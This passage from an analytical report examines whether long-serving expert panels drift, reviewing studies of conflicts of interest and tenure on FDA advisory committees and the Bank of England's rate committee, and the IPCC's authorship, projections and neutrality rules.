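| Searle Civil Justice Institute | 316 meetings, 1997–2012 | The institute, with drug company lawyers among its overseers | Odds 1.23 times as high (0.8 to 1.9) | 5 of 236 |
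| Pham-Kanter | 379 meetings, 1997–2011 | A funder outside the US government | Odds 1.49 times as high if they had no other tie (1.0 to 2.1) | Not in the published summary |

The ranges of the Searle and Pham-Kanter results overlap almost completely, although only the Pham-Kanter result is statistically significant. The Searle report included too few votes by members with sponsor ties to rule out a moderate bias, so its lack of a significant result is weak evidence that no bias exists.

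The definition of a tie matters more. The Searle Civil Justice Institute counted only conflicts that needed a waiver, while Ackerley and colleagues counted every tie the official read out, including some trivial holdings. They also put members with ties to both the sponsor and a competitor into both groups, which blurs the distinction that Pham-Kanter drew. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow measure were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while those with conflicts under a broader measure were significantly less likely to. Cooper and Golec had both worked on the Searle report, so their paper is not an independent check on it.

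All these studies also leave out people whose conflicts the FDA judged too large to tolerate. If the remaining members show little bias, the screening may be the reason, so the studies don't show that the FDA could safely stop screening.

Cooper and Golec found that the 2007 law, which made screening stricter, led to a sharp drop in the average expertise of committee members, and that votes for approval went up. If members' ties had made committees lenient, those votes should have gone down. But the same law also required the FDA to send every drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or explain why it hadn't, so committees may have started to see more of the easy cases.

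Some ties never appear in the data. The FDA can authorize a member to take part despite a relationship that only looks like a conflict, such as a role in a charity that the sponsor funds, and it doesn't publish the authorization. Xu and colleagues (2017) counted 201 of these authorizations at 385 meetings between 2008 and 2014. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked for such relationships themselves. At 38% of the 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the group took money from the sponsor. They did not test whether those representatives voted differently.

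*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026), the most recent overview, covers 18 studies and describes the evidence on members' votes as mixed. The evidence on members of the public who speak at the meetings is much more consistent. Those with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of speaking in the drug's favour. Sponsors often pay for such speakers to travel to the meeting, so they can choose people who like the drug, but they can't choose the committee's members.

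### Why removing members with ties rarely changes the result

Studies that recounted the votes without members who had ties found that few outcomes would have changed. Ackerley and colleagues found seven changes, six of which were from a majority to an even split or the reverse. The seventh was at a 2007 meeting on FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, where a 9–6 vote in favour of its use in young children would have become a vote against.

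Even when ties influence members' votes, they would rarely change a committee's decision. If two of a committee's twelve voters have ties, and each is nine percentage points more likely to vote yes because of them, as in the Pham-Kanter example, the committee gets an average of 0.18 extra yes votes per meeting, or about one every five or six meetings. That vote changes the outcome only if the result is very close, and nearly half of the meetings in the recount by Ackerley and colleagues were unanimous.

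The recounts made the margin less favourable to the drug more often than they made it more favourable, at 31 meetings against 8 in Lurie and colleagues' study. The Searle Civil Justice Institute points out that removing members at random would usually have the same effect, because most votes are for approval, so the shift alone doesn't show bias. When Ackerley and colleagues left out the unanimous meetings, removing members with sponsor ties made the margin less favourable 19 times and more favourable 18 times.

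Members with ties can sometimes decide a result. Many members at the COX-2 meeting had ties, and two recommendations would have been different without their votes. The meeting fell outside the period that Lurie and colleagues studied. Their method would have excluded it anyway, because the FDA had classed it as a general discussion.

A recount also removes a member's vote but not the effect of what that member said to the others. Members seem to influence each other. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of FDA panels on heart devices from 1997 to 2005, found that members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the losing minority.

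A count of yes votes also can't show who was right. The Searle report describes a study by Susan Moffitt that came closer to showing this by following drugs after approval. Drugs that had gone to a committee were less likely to run into safety problems later, but problems were more common when the committee had included members with conflicts of interest. This may be because those members voted to approve worse drugs. It may also be because the FDA grants more waivers when a drug is so new that most of the people who understand it have worked with its maker.

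### Interests other than money

The forms FDA panel members fill in mostly cover money, and Ackerley and colleagues left out intellectual conflicts because they are hard to measure. But a member can also have a stake in a specialty, a theory or a cause, and there are signs that these stakes matter at least as much as financial ones.

The strongest evidence comes from a Searle Civil Justice Institute report on a different question. Among people voting on the same drug, consumer representatives had 0.57 times the experts' odds of voting for approval, and patient representatives had 2.24 times. If experts vote yes 63% of the time, that is about 49% for consumer representatives and 79% for patient representatives. Both differences are highly significant, while the effect of a financial conflict in the same analysis was not. Whether a member was permanent or temporary did not matter either. Representatives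 are there to speak for a group, so this is hardly misconduct, but it does suggest that a panel's sponsor could change its votes more by changing the mix of members than by policing their shareholdings. An earlier version of Cooper and Golec's *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* similarly found that experts' level of expertise and their associations with advocacy groups explained votes better than their financial interests did.

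Members of medical guideline panels can have a professional interest in their advice, because they often belong to the specialty that provides the treatment or test. Norris and colleagues (2012) studied 12 guidelines on whether women in their forties with an average risk of breast cancer should have routine mammograms. Eight recommended routine screening and four did not. All five panels that included a radiologist recommended it, compared with three of the seven without one. Primary care doctors made up 38% of the authors on the panels that recommended screening and 90% on the others. Panels were also more likely to recommend screening if the lead author had recently published more on diagnosing and treating breast disease.

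Twelve guidelines is a small sample. If radiologists made no difference, all five panels with radiologists would still have been among the eight that recommended screening about 7% of the time. Even if the pattern is real, it is hard to interpret. Radiologists earn money from mammograms, but they also know the test well and have seen the cancers it finds. Primary care doctors see more of the women who go through biopsies that find no cancer. The same training gives doctors expertise in a test and a stake in it, so readers can't tell from a disclosure form which one influenced a recommendation.

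A systematic review in the BMJ by Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020) pooled studies of guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and review articles. Across all four, documents whose authors had financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favour the drug or device (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). For advisory committee reports alone, the figure was 1.20 (0.99 to 1.45), so the result for panels is less certain than that for expert writing in general. The reviewers found only one study of specialty interests, the one on mammography. There is therefore much less evidence on professional interests than on financial ones, even though every specialist on a panel has a profession and many have no ties to a company.

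All of this is evidence of bias, not of drift, since members can have such interests from their first meeting. The studies of FDA votes mostly pool many years into a single figure, so they can't show whether members gave in to their interests more the longer they served. They do show that the share of members with financial ties fell steeply after 2007, because Congress had changed the rules.

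## Do members judge differently the longer they serve?

The ideal test of whether service changes a member's judgment would compare that member's early and late votes on similar cases. The studies of FDA committees instead compare members who have served for different lengths of time. A difference could mean that members change, or that a certain kind of member stays. The best evidence on individuals comes from the Bank of England, which publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee votes.

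### Permanent, temporary and chairing members

The Searle Civil Justice Institute found that permanent members of FDA committees, who serve four-year terms, voted for approval at almost the same rate as temporary members, who usually come for a single meeting. Among members without a financial conflict, permanent members voted for approval 62.7% of the time, temporary members 61.7% and committee chairs 64.7%. If serving a full term made people more lenient or more severe, permanent and temporary members should vote differently.

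The institute then compared the odds of a yes vote, allowing for conflicts and for whether the member was an expert or a representative of consumers or patients. Temporary members had 0.94 or 0.95 times the odds of permanent members, depending on the version of the analysis, and chairs had 1.08 or 1.09 times. When the institute compared only people voting on the same drug, a stricter test that excluded unanimous votes, the ratios were 1.06 or 1.07 for temporary members and 1.23 to 1.26 for chairs. None of these results is statistically significant.

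The institute published p-values without margins of error. The p-values from the same-drug test imply that the true ratio is probably between 0.9 and 1.3 for temporary members and between 0.9 and 1.7 for chairs. If permanent members vote yes 63% of the time, temporary members would probably do so 60% to 69% of the time and chairs 61% to 74%. The data rule out a large gap between permanent and temporary members, but chairs could be noticeably more favourable to drugs.

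However, whether members are permanent or temporary is a poor measure of how long they have served. The institute grouped permanent members at their first meeting with those finishing their fourth year, and a temporary member may have come back many times. Permanent and temporary members also sit through the same discussion, so comparing them would miss any change that affected the whole committee.

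### Experience on FDA committees

In *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022) measured length of service by numbering each member's meetings in order. Across 521 votes on medical devices between 2011 and mid-2016, the odds of a member voting against approval rather than for it rose by about 10% with each additional meeting (95% confidence interval 1% to 20%). On that estimate, leaving abstentions aside, a member with a 25% chance of voting no at a first meeting would have a 33% chance at the fifth.

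They suggest that members go through a learning curve, and that experienced ones are more confident about pointing out a device's weaknesses. But the pattern could also come from differences between the devices under review, which the analysis did not account for. A member's meeting count can only rise over time, so weak devices late in the period would make members seem to grow more severe with experience. A few such devices might be enough, since the majority favoured approval at 43 of the 49 meetings. The count also started in January 2011, so a member who had already served for years was counted as new.

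*Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) uses far more data and a better comparison. It covers 10,390 votes by 1,647 members on 803 questions that FDA committees considered between 2007 and 2020. Canen and Iaryczower measured experience by the number of earlier questions a member had taken part in. Their preferred analysis compares members voting on the same question, so the quality of the product can't explain the result.

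More experienced members were less likely to vote yes. Each of a member's first few questions lowered the probability of a yes vote by up to 1.5 percentage points (standard error 0.4), and the effect then levelled off and reversed. Canen and Iaryczower's published coefficients imply that a member with seven earlier questions was about 6 points less likely to vote yes than a newcomer. The coefficients are heavily rounded, so the gap could be anything from 3 to 8 points, and the probability could be lowest anywhere between about 5 and 15 questions. The decline may be steeper on questions about whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks, which call for more of a value judgment than questions about safety or effectiveness alone, but the evidence for this is weaker.

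In another version, they compared votes within each committee but across different questions. The initial effect was 0.6 points with a standard error of 1.1, which they could not distinguish from zero. This is consistent with the first result of 1.5 points, which is well within the margin of error.

The effect would seldom change a committee's decision. Twelve members who had each already voted on seven questions would cast about 0.7 fewer yes votes, on average, than twelve newcomers, and the winning side typically has 86% of the votes, or about ten out of twelve.

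This is some evidence against the idea that long service makes a panel friendlier to industry, since the experienced members were more sceptical. But it doesn't show that anyone changed. FDA staff decide which temporary members to invite back, and if they prefer people who ask awkward questions, the experienced group will be more sceptical even if no member's voting changes. Canen and Iaryczower ran one regression that would deal with this problem, because it compared each member's votes with the same member's other votes, but they didn't include experience in it.

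### Different standards or different information

A member might vote no because the evidence looks weak or because they demand a lot of evidence. Canen and Iaryczower built a model of committee deliberation to separate these two reasons. In the model, a product is either good or bad, nobody knows which, and members update their beliefs as company and FDA staff answer questions. Each member votes yes if the chance that the product is good reaches a personal threshold, which depends on how they weigh letting in a bad product against keeping out a good one. A member who considers the first mistake three times as bad as the second will vote yes only if the chance that the product is good is at least 75%.

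To measure the evidence members heard, the researchers used the explanations members must give for their votes. A program identified which words tended to accompany yes votes and which tended to accompany no votes, then used those words to score each stretch of the presenters' speech. This gave a running estimate of how favourable the evidence had been by the time of the vote. Members who heard the same evidence but voted differently had to differ in their thresholds for voting yes or in the beliefs they brought to the meeting.

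The model can't be used to tell whether experience changes members' prior beliefs or how much proof they demand, because a member who arrives with more doubts and a member who demands more proof will both vote no. Canen and Iaryczower simply assumed that experience works through prior beliefs. A veteran may have learned that promising trials often disappoint, which would be a gain in knowledge, or may just have become harder to satisfy.

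They estimated that seven of 15 committees had more than an 80% chance of reaching the correct recommendation, and that four had less than a 50% chance. To find out why, they started with the cancer drug committee and replaced its preferences, information and meeting length with those of every other committee, one at a time and in every possible order. The four weak committees did badly almost entirely because of their members' preferences. Three of them, including those on antimicrobial drugs and on hormone and metabolic drugs, nearly always backed good products but seldom rejected bad ones. The committee on heart and kidney drugs had the opposite problem.

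"Correct" here means correct according to the model. Canen and Iaryczower didn't check whether the products later proved safe or effective, so a committee could get a poor score because the program misread the presentations. If the estimates are roughly right, a lasting change in members' standards could do more damage than a decline in the information they receive. But standards varied mostly between cases, and members judging the same case differed fairly little.

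They also simulated replacing whole committees with government scientists or with researchers from the ten highest-ranked research institutions. Either change often improved the recommendations slightly, but neither helped every committee. Removing deliberation was much worse, lowering accuracy by more than 10 percentage points at eight committees. None of these simulations changed how long members had served.

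### Following the same people at the Bank of England

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has nine members, five from inside the Bank and four from outside. Terms are normally three years, or five for the governor and deputy governors. Hansen and McMahon (2016), in *First Impressions Matter*, studied 1,246 votes cast at the committee's monthly meetings from 1997 to March 2009. They reduced each meeting to a choice between a higher and a lower interest rate, where a vote for the higher rate is tougher on inflation.

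After their first 18 meetings, members were 9.2 percentage points less likely to vote for the higher rate. This figure comes from comparing members' votes with their own earlier votes and with those of colleagues at the same meeting, so changes in membership or the economy cannot easily explain it. Most of the shift came after the first year, with no significant further change after the second or third. Members did not vote differently in the last nine months of a term, when they might have been thinking about reappointment or their next job.

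Members' votes can change even when their standards don't. Hansen and McMahon give an example in which votes for the higher rate fall by about nine points solely because members become better at reading the economy. They therefore estimated separately how accurately members read the economy and how much evidence of inflation they needed before voting for the higher rate. With experience, members became no more accurate but required much more evidence.

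They express that standard as odds, which convert to the probabilities below. Each probability is roughly how likely an average member had to think inflationary conditions were before voting for the higher rate.

| Members | First 18 meetings | Later meetings |
|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 76% |
| From inside the Bank | 15% | 44% |
| From outside the Bank | 59% | 88% |

Both groups moved in the same direction, and members became 16 points more likely to dissent from the committee's decision. Hansen and McMahon also found that members who were already relaxed about inflation changed the most. That result is less reliable than it looks because they classified members partly by their later votes. Anyone who rarely voted for higher rates as a veteran would count as relaxed about inflation and would also tend to show a large drop. Comparing insiders with outsiders avoids this problem and shows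 the same widening gap in the odds.

### Why central bankers change

Hansen and McMahon argue that new members act tougher on inflation than they are. If the public expects a committee to tolerate inflation, inflation becomes harder to control. The public doesn't yet know a newcomer's views, so each vote for a higher interest rate helps persuade people that the newcomer is serious about inflation. Once members have that reputation, they can vote as they prefer, so on this account the veterans had their bias from the start rather than acquiring it on the committee.

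The pretence may even be useful. In simulations of 60 meetings, a committee whose newcomers behaved this way made 4.0 mistakes on average, compared with 6.3 for a committee in which everyone voted like a veteran. This may be because someone who wanted only to minimize mistakes would vote for the higher rate whenever inflationary conditions were more than 50% likely, and the newcomers' threshold in the table (47%) is much closer to that than the veterans' (76%).

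Learning is a less convincing explanation, because people who watch the same economy for years should come to agree about how it works, but these members moved apart.

Berk, Bierut and Meade (2011), in *Member Type and Tenure Effects in the Bank of England's MPC*, favour a third explanation, that newcomers go along with their colleagues until they gain experience. They examined 494 votes from 2000 to 2008, leaving out the committee's first three years and everyone's votes after their third year of service. Insiders and outsiders preferred similar interest rates in their first two years of service, but in the third year the outsiders preferred lower rates.

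Their raw figures fit this explanation for insiders, who dissented in 5.5% of their votes in the first year and 13.5% in the third. The fit is poor for outsiders, who already dissented in 22.6% of their votes in the first year and only slightly more often later. But the direction of their dissent changed, because on average they wanted slightly higher rates than the committee chose in their first year and lower ones in their second and third. People who are afraid to disagree don't dissent in more than a fifth of their votes, so signalling seems a better explanation for the outsiders, while deference may explain some of the insiders' behaviour.

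Deference may also explain a contrary pattern in the United States. Hansen and McMahon cite a 2012 study by Johnson, Ellis and Kotenko, which found that the presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks became tougher on inflation towards the end of their service. Johnson and colleagues think the presidents held back their views at first because the chair pressed for consensus. Whether central bankers become softer or tougher on inflation over time may therefore depend on what their committee expects of newcomers.

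### What carries over to scientific panels

Signalling probably does not explain the FDA results. New members have a reason to signal toughness only if doing so would change how some audience behaves. Hansen and McMahon suggest that financial regulators have such an audience, because banks take fewer risks if they expect punishment. A drug committee might similarly hope to deter companies from submitting weak applications. But its members would then be strictest when they were new, and the FDA data suggest the opposite.

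New members could defer to the majority on almost any panel. FDA committees usually favour approval, so newcomers who defer will mostly vote for it, then vote against it more often once they trust their own judgment. This fits the direction of both FDA studies of experience. If deference is the explanation, experienced members should also dissent more often, but Maisel-Campbell and colleagues found no clear effect. Each extra meeting multiplied the odds of not voting with the majority by 1.04, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.14.

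If members' votes change because they defer to others at first, that would be a reason to keep them longer, since their early votes would reflect less of their own judgment. Berk and colleagues draw that conclusion and recommend longer terms for outsiders. Hansen and McMahon value the newcomers' toughness and recommend regular turnover. Both teams studied the same committee, so evidence that members change is not enough on its own to determine how long they should serve.

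The Bank's members are also unusual in that they answer nearly the same question at every meeting, and their votes set the interest rate. A scientific adviser may assess a vaccine at one meeting and a painkiller at another. If a panel issues a single agreed report, there are no individual votes to compare. Even when members do vote, researchers can't tell from the votes whether an experienced member who rejects more drugs is assessing them better or has started to campaign against them.

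These studies also do not cover the long periods of service that worry critics most. Three quarters of the people in Canen and Iaryczower's data had less than three years' experience on FDA committees. At the Bank of England, the average member served for 46 meetings, or a little under four years, and only Mervyn King served throughout the period Hansen and McMahon studied. Members do seem to judge differently after a year or two, but neither set of votes shows how a panel might change if the same scientists sat on it for fifteen years.

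## Has the climate panel moved from assessment to advocacy?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes text that everyone involved has agreed to, so its authors leave no voting records like those of the FDA's committees or the Bank of England. Researchers have instead studied who writes the reports and how well old projections have held up. Their results matter outside climate science because the IPCC has become a template for other expert bodies. Tony Oweke places the United Nations' new panel on AI in the same lineage in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

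### A standing body with temporary authors

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, created the IPCC in 1988. According to the UK government's guidance for experts, *Contributing to the IPCC* (2025), the Panel consists of representatives of member governments. At the start of each assessment cycle, which takes six or seven years, they elect a Bureau to provide scientific leadership. It includes a chair, vice-chairs and two co-chairs for each of three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II covers its impacts and how to adapt to them, and Working Group III covers how to limit it (mitigation).

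Governments and international organizations nominate authors for each cycle, and the Bureau makes the final choice, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* notes. Bureau members and their support staff also search their own academic networks for candidates. The authors are volunteers who assess published studies and do no new research for the IPCC. They revise their drafts after outside experts and governments comment. Delegates then meet the lead authors and go through each summary for policymakers line by line until they all accept the wording. They do not edit the underlying chapters this way.

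Only part of the IPCC is permanent. The member governments and a secretariat of about a dozen people stay, but the Bureau's term ends with each assessment cycle and the ad hoc author teams break up. Theories that attribute drift to long service therefore apply to the IPCC's authors only if the same people keep coming back.

Under the IPCC's governing principles, reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", although they may deal objectively with matters relevant to particular policies. Authors may therefore report how far a carbon tax of a given size would cut emissions and what it would cost poor households, but may not recommend that a government adopt one. Governments have amended the principles only twice since 1991, in 1998 and 2013, according to an IPCC background paper (2026).

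The IPCC's first report, completed in 1990, was in one way closer to advocacy than its later ones. Working Group III had to formulate "response strategies" to climate change, and many of its authors were government officials and negotiators. Any measure of drift from the panel's early practice has to take this as its starting point.

### Authors who keep coming back

Venturini, De Pryck and Ackland (2022), in *Bridging in network organisations*, compiled a list of everyone who served as a delegate or a senior author in the IPCC's first five assessment cycles. Of the 5,554 people listed, 1,316 (about 24%) served in the same role and the same working group in more than one cycle. In the fifth cycle, which ended in 2014, 20% of authors had such experience, compared with 6% of government delegates. Turnover was therefore lower among the scientists than among the delegates, but most of the scientists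 were still new to their role.

Returning participants were most common in the third cycle, around 2001, and less common afterwards, so the panel does not appear to have steadily closed itself to newcomers. The trend may since have reversed in Working Group III. According to the IPCC, 47% of the 278 experts chosen for the group's sixth-cycle report were new to the organization, compared with 73% of authors in the fifth cycle, though the IPCC may not have counted experience the same way in both cases.

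A head count also doesn't measure influence. In a 2016 study, Esteve Corbera and three colleagues mapped which contributors to the fifth-cycle mitigation report had written papers together. A few people were highly connected, and many of them had passed through the same few institutions. Two of the team, Hughes and Paterson, then looked more closely at the 279 people who worked on the report. In *Narrowing the climate field* (2017), they identified a core of 44, made up of the 20 best-connected authors and everyone with more than 15 papers cited in the report. Of these 44, 39 were men, 27 were European and 17 were economists.

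Many of the 44 had links to the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre in Austria that coordinates computer modelling of energy use and emissions. The table compares the 44 with mitigation authors generally.

| | Authors generally | The core of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| New to the IPCC | 73% | 32% |
| Had worked at IIASA or written with someone who had | 36% | 77% |
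| Published work to fill gaps that the fifth assessment had identified | 46% | 67% |
| Doing the same for the sixth assessment | 46% | 92% |

Some of these contrasts are weaker than they look. Hughes and Paterson picked the 44 partly for their co-authorship links, so a large share of them were bound to be connected to the biggest modelling centre. Highly cited scientists tend to be older, so they have had more chances to serve before. The last two rows come from a survey that only 62 of 275 people answered, and the percentages for the core group could come from as few as twelve replies (8 and 11 of 12).

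The citation counts are more reliable. The 38 most-cited authors, about one in seven of the team, received 53% of citations to work by team members. Another 71 authors had nothing cited except earlier IPCC reports. They included 49 of the 101 authors from the global South, but only 22 of the 178 from the North.

The core authors also write much of what they later assess. At the first authors' meeting, in July 2011, the report's managers asked each chapter team to look for gaps in the literature and consider how to fill them before the October 2013 deadline. One lead author objected that the IPCC should not skew research in this way. The team for the chapter on farming and forestry later published a joint article signed by every author except the review editors. Four of the 17 signatories had no other work cited in the report. At the other extreme, the report's bibliography lists 73 publications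 by one lead author, the Dutch modeller Detlef van Vuuren, nearly all published after the previous assessment.

This practice can reasonably be defended, because governments ask questions that the literature sometimes can't answer, and the people who have just read all of it know best what is missing. But the practice gives authors a professional interest in the text, since they are assessing a field they have contributed to heavily. It resembles the mild capture discussed earlier, in which researchers steer a public body towards their own kind of research.

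Such steering could affect policy without any author intending it. Thirteen of the 44 had some role in the chapter on how the world might cut its emissions, which relies on large models of energy and the economy. If those models can represent a new type of power station more easily than a change in how people live, the power station will get more attention. Hughes and Paterson conclude that the report gives a limited picture of the social and political research on mitigation. But they measured who had influence, not what those people believed, and didn't test whether chapters with more returning authors reached different conclusions. Corbera wrote in *Guest blog by Esteve Corbera (ICTA-UAB, Spain)* that the 2016 study did not challenge the authors' professionalism or the report's main messages.

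The panel's authorship has become more varied. Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* reports that the first assessment had about 100 authors, fewer than 10% of them women and fewer than 20% working in the global South. In the seventh cycle, 42% are from institutions in the South. But nationality is an imperfect guide to outlook. Corbera points out that most of the fifth-cycle mitigation authors had trained in the United States or Britain, whichever country they represented.

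### Do the projections exaggerate?

Critics have long accused climate scientists of exaggerating the danger to win attention and funding. If IPCC authors had become campaigners, their projections should overstate the danger, increasingly so over time.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), reviewed earlier comparisons between projections and outcomes and found that the projections had tended to understate the effects of climate change. In 2001 the IPCC had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than the models had indicated, and none of the projections included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost may release. Warming itself was within the projected range. They call this pattern "erring on the side of least drama", and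 argue that scientists prize restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

One of Brysse and colleagues' examples is the West Antarctic ice sheet, which could raise sea level by three to six metres over centuries or millennia. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, satellites and field teams found parts of it changing much faster than the models had simulated. The report's authors calculated what they could (the expansion of warming water, and melting from glaciers and the surface of the ice sheets) and assumed that the flow of ice into the sea would stay roughly constant. This gave a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. They could instead have used the models with warnings, added rough estimates from simpler methods, or labelled their total as a probable minimum. The report disclosed that it had left out any faster ice flow, but some scientists soon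 published estimates as high as two metres. Several of the report's authors told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgment possible at the time.

Fear of criticism may contribute to understatement of risks. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Conservative newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would not put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, said in an interview that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's climate scenarios were worse than the published ones. If he is right, the authors were understating the risks to protect their assessment's credibility, which would also be a failure of neutrality, but in the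 opposite direction from the one critics allege.

In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019) calls these examples "weak tea". He thinks they reflect a preference for things that scientists can quantify, and notes that some researchers readily make dramatic predictions. Another scientist replied in a comment under the article that such researchers are exceptions, and that writing by consensus pulls a text towards the least that everyone can accept.

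The ice sheet case fits both explanations, because the process the authors could not model was also the frightening one. A better test would be a poorly understood process that made the outlook less serious. Authors who prefer results they can quantify would leave it out too, while authors who dislike drama would be inclined to mention it. Neither Brysse and colleagues nor Schmidt offers such a case.

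Later comparisons suggest that the underestimates were smaller and less consistent than they seemed in 2013. In 1996 the IPCC projected that the sea would most likely rise by almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and it rose by 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated other contributions by about 1 centimetre. *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (2026) finds that projections were too high in some regions and too low in others, and that they tended to overestimate the rise caused by added water.

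The panel has also exaggerated at times, as when its 2007 report on impacts wrongly stated that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Brysse and colleagues drew mainly on Working Group I, so their argument may not hold for the other two groups, where the evidence is often thinner and there are fewer measurements to check it against.

Whether the panel drifted depends more on how its errors changed over time than on their average. Brysse and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis in which Roger Pielke found that the 1990 report had projected more warming and sea-level rise than later occurred. Taken together, the next three reports' temperature projections matched observations, but two of the three projected too little sea-level rise. Four reports are a small sample, and better models may explain most of the change. But in the physical science, where projections can be checked against outcomes,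 the IPCC did not become more alarmist during its first two decades.

### The 2010 review and what its leaders say

The glacier error caused a scandal in early 2010, soon after hackers published emails between prominent climate scientists. That March the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The review did not cover the science. The council's report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), addressed three complaints relevant to whether the panel had drifted into advocacy.

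The reviewers noted that critics had accused IPCC leaders of publicly promoting particular climate policies, and warned that such advocacy could only damage the panel's credibility. They recommended rules on who may speak for the IPCC and how. They thought the chair's maximum tenure, two terms of about six years each, was too long for such a contested and fast-moving field, and proposed limiting it to one assessment. They called for a strict conflict-of-interest policy, which the IPCC then lacked, for both its leaders and its authors. They also recommended an executive committee, more transparency and more room for alternative views, according to PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010).

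Governments adopted much of this within two years. At meetings in Abu Dhabi and Kampala in 2011, they approved a conflict-of-interest policy and limited the chair, vice-chairs and co-chairs to one term in the same post unless governments agree to an exception (letter from the IPCC, 2012). In Geneva in June 2012, they added a communications strategy and revised the election rules.

The conflict-of-interest policy is also meant to separate authors from the governments that approve their work. Venturini and colleagues report that Stefan Rahmstorf, a lead author of the 2007 report on physical science, also sat with the German delegation when governments negotiated the summaries. He spoke about several statements in which he had an interest. Under the new policy, people who prepare a report should avoid being in a position to approve it on a government's behalf. Authors and delegates seem to have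 been separating already, since they overlap less in the recent cycles than in the early ones in Venturini and colleagues' map of the IPCC's membership.

The panel's leaders are harder to keep out of politics. In *Scientists in Multilateral Diplomacy*, De Pryck and Gaveau (2023) study Bureau members as an example of "transnational diplomat-scientists", experts who increasingly act as diplomats while countries negotiate environmental agreements. The IPCC (2018) requires Bureau members to declare their interests and follow the communications guidelines, but also to maintain the panel's reputation and "promote its products". A chair who publicizes a report on the dangers of warming will often sound like a campaigner, even when repeating the text exactly.

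The review is good evidence that advocacy by the IPCC's leaders had become a problem for its reputation. It is weaker evidence of drift, because the reviewers did not compare Pachauri's statements with those of earlier chairs. The problem may have come from one outspoken person, or from greater press attention after the IPCC shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007.

### Should the IPCC prescribe?

Some scientists now want the IPCC to advocate openly. In 2023 several of its lead authors told the Guardian that the panel should be free to prescribe policies. They argued that governments already have ample evidence of the problem and that another neutral summary will achieve little. That year, Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues, mostly social scientists, argued in Nature Climate Change that the panel needs institutional reform to remain relevant as climate politics changes, and outlined three possible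 paths for it.

The case against the IPCC recommending policies starts with its unusual relationship with governments. Delegates from oil-exporting countries approve the same summaries as delegates from islands at risk of flooding, so no government can easily dismiss the findings later. They would be much less likely to agree on a list of recommended policies, and the panel would lose that advantage if it published one without them. Recommending policies would also require value judgments about who should bear the costs, on which climate scientists have no special authority. Supporters of prescription can answer that the panel already makes value judgments when it chooses which options to model, and that stating them openly would be more honest. Jasanoff's account of hybrid judgment supports the claim that the panel already makes value judgments, but it doesn't justify letting the panel's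 authors choose policy.

If governments permitted recommendations, reports that made them would not count as drift, because the panel's mandate would have changed. The authors are asking for permission, which also suggests that the neutrality rule still restrains what they publish.

The governments that sponsor the panel put pressure on its work. Throughout 2025 they argued over when the seventh-cycle reports should appear. Many wanted all three in time for the next review of progress under the Paris Agreement, in 2028, while others said that schedule would be too rushed, especially for developing countries. According to Oweke, approving the reports has become harder as climate change has become more politicized. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) examine government comments on the draft summary of the latest mitigation report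 and argue that ties between authors and governments of the same nationality can bias the text. Pressure from governments need not push the panel towards stronger climate policy, because those that want weaker wording can apply it too.

Of the five complaints about drift, the record best supports the one about campaigning outside the panel, at least for some leaders and authors. There is also good evidence that the people who write the mitigation reports have a professional interest in what they assess. The evidence that the panel's membership has narrowed is mixed, since a core of modellers keeps returning while the rest of the authorship has broadened. New authors learn to publish for the next assessment, but no study shows that their standards of evidence change as they serve.

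The most important complaint, that the reports themselves have moved from describing to recommending, has the least support. The panel had a working group for formulating responses from the start, and its later projections of warming and sea level were no more alarmist than its first. The reports on mitigation could still be an exception. A report can favour one option by modelling it in more detail than the rest, and comparisons of policies, unlike the projections, can't be checked against thirty years of satellite measurements.

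## What happened to long-lived panels on particular technologies?

The IPCC answers to nearly two hundred governments with different aims, but a panel on one technology more often answers to a single agency, which may be promoting the technology it asks the panel to judge. Four standing panels lasted long enough, and caused enough controversy, to be well documented. The first advised on many technologies, but its best-known disputes were about two of them.

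| Panel | Years | Who chose the members | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's Science Advisory Committee | 1957–1973 | The US president; 18 members on staggered four-year terms | A supersonic airliner and missile defence |
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | 1974–2019 | The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | How strictly to control genetic engineering |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | By statute since 1957 | The US nuclear regulator; up to 15 members on four-year terms | How severe an accident a reactor must withstand |
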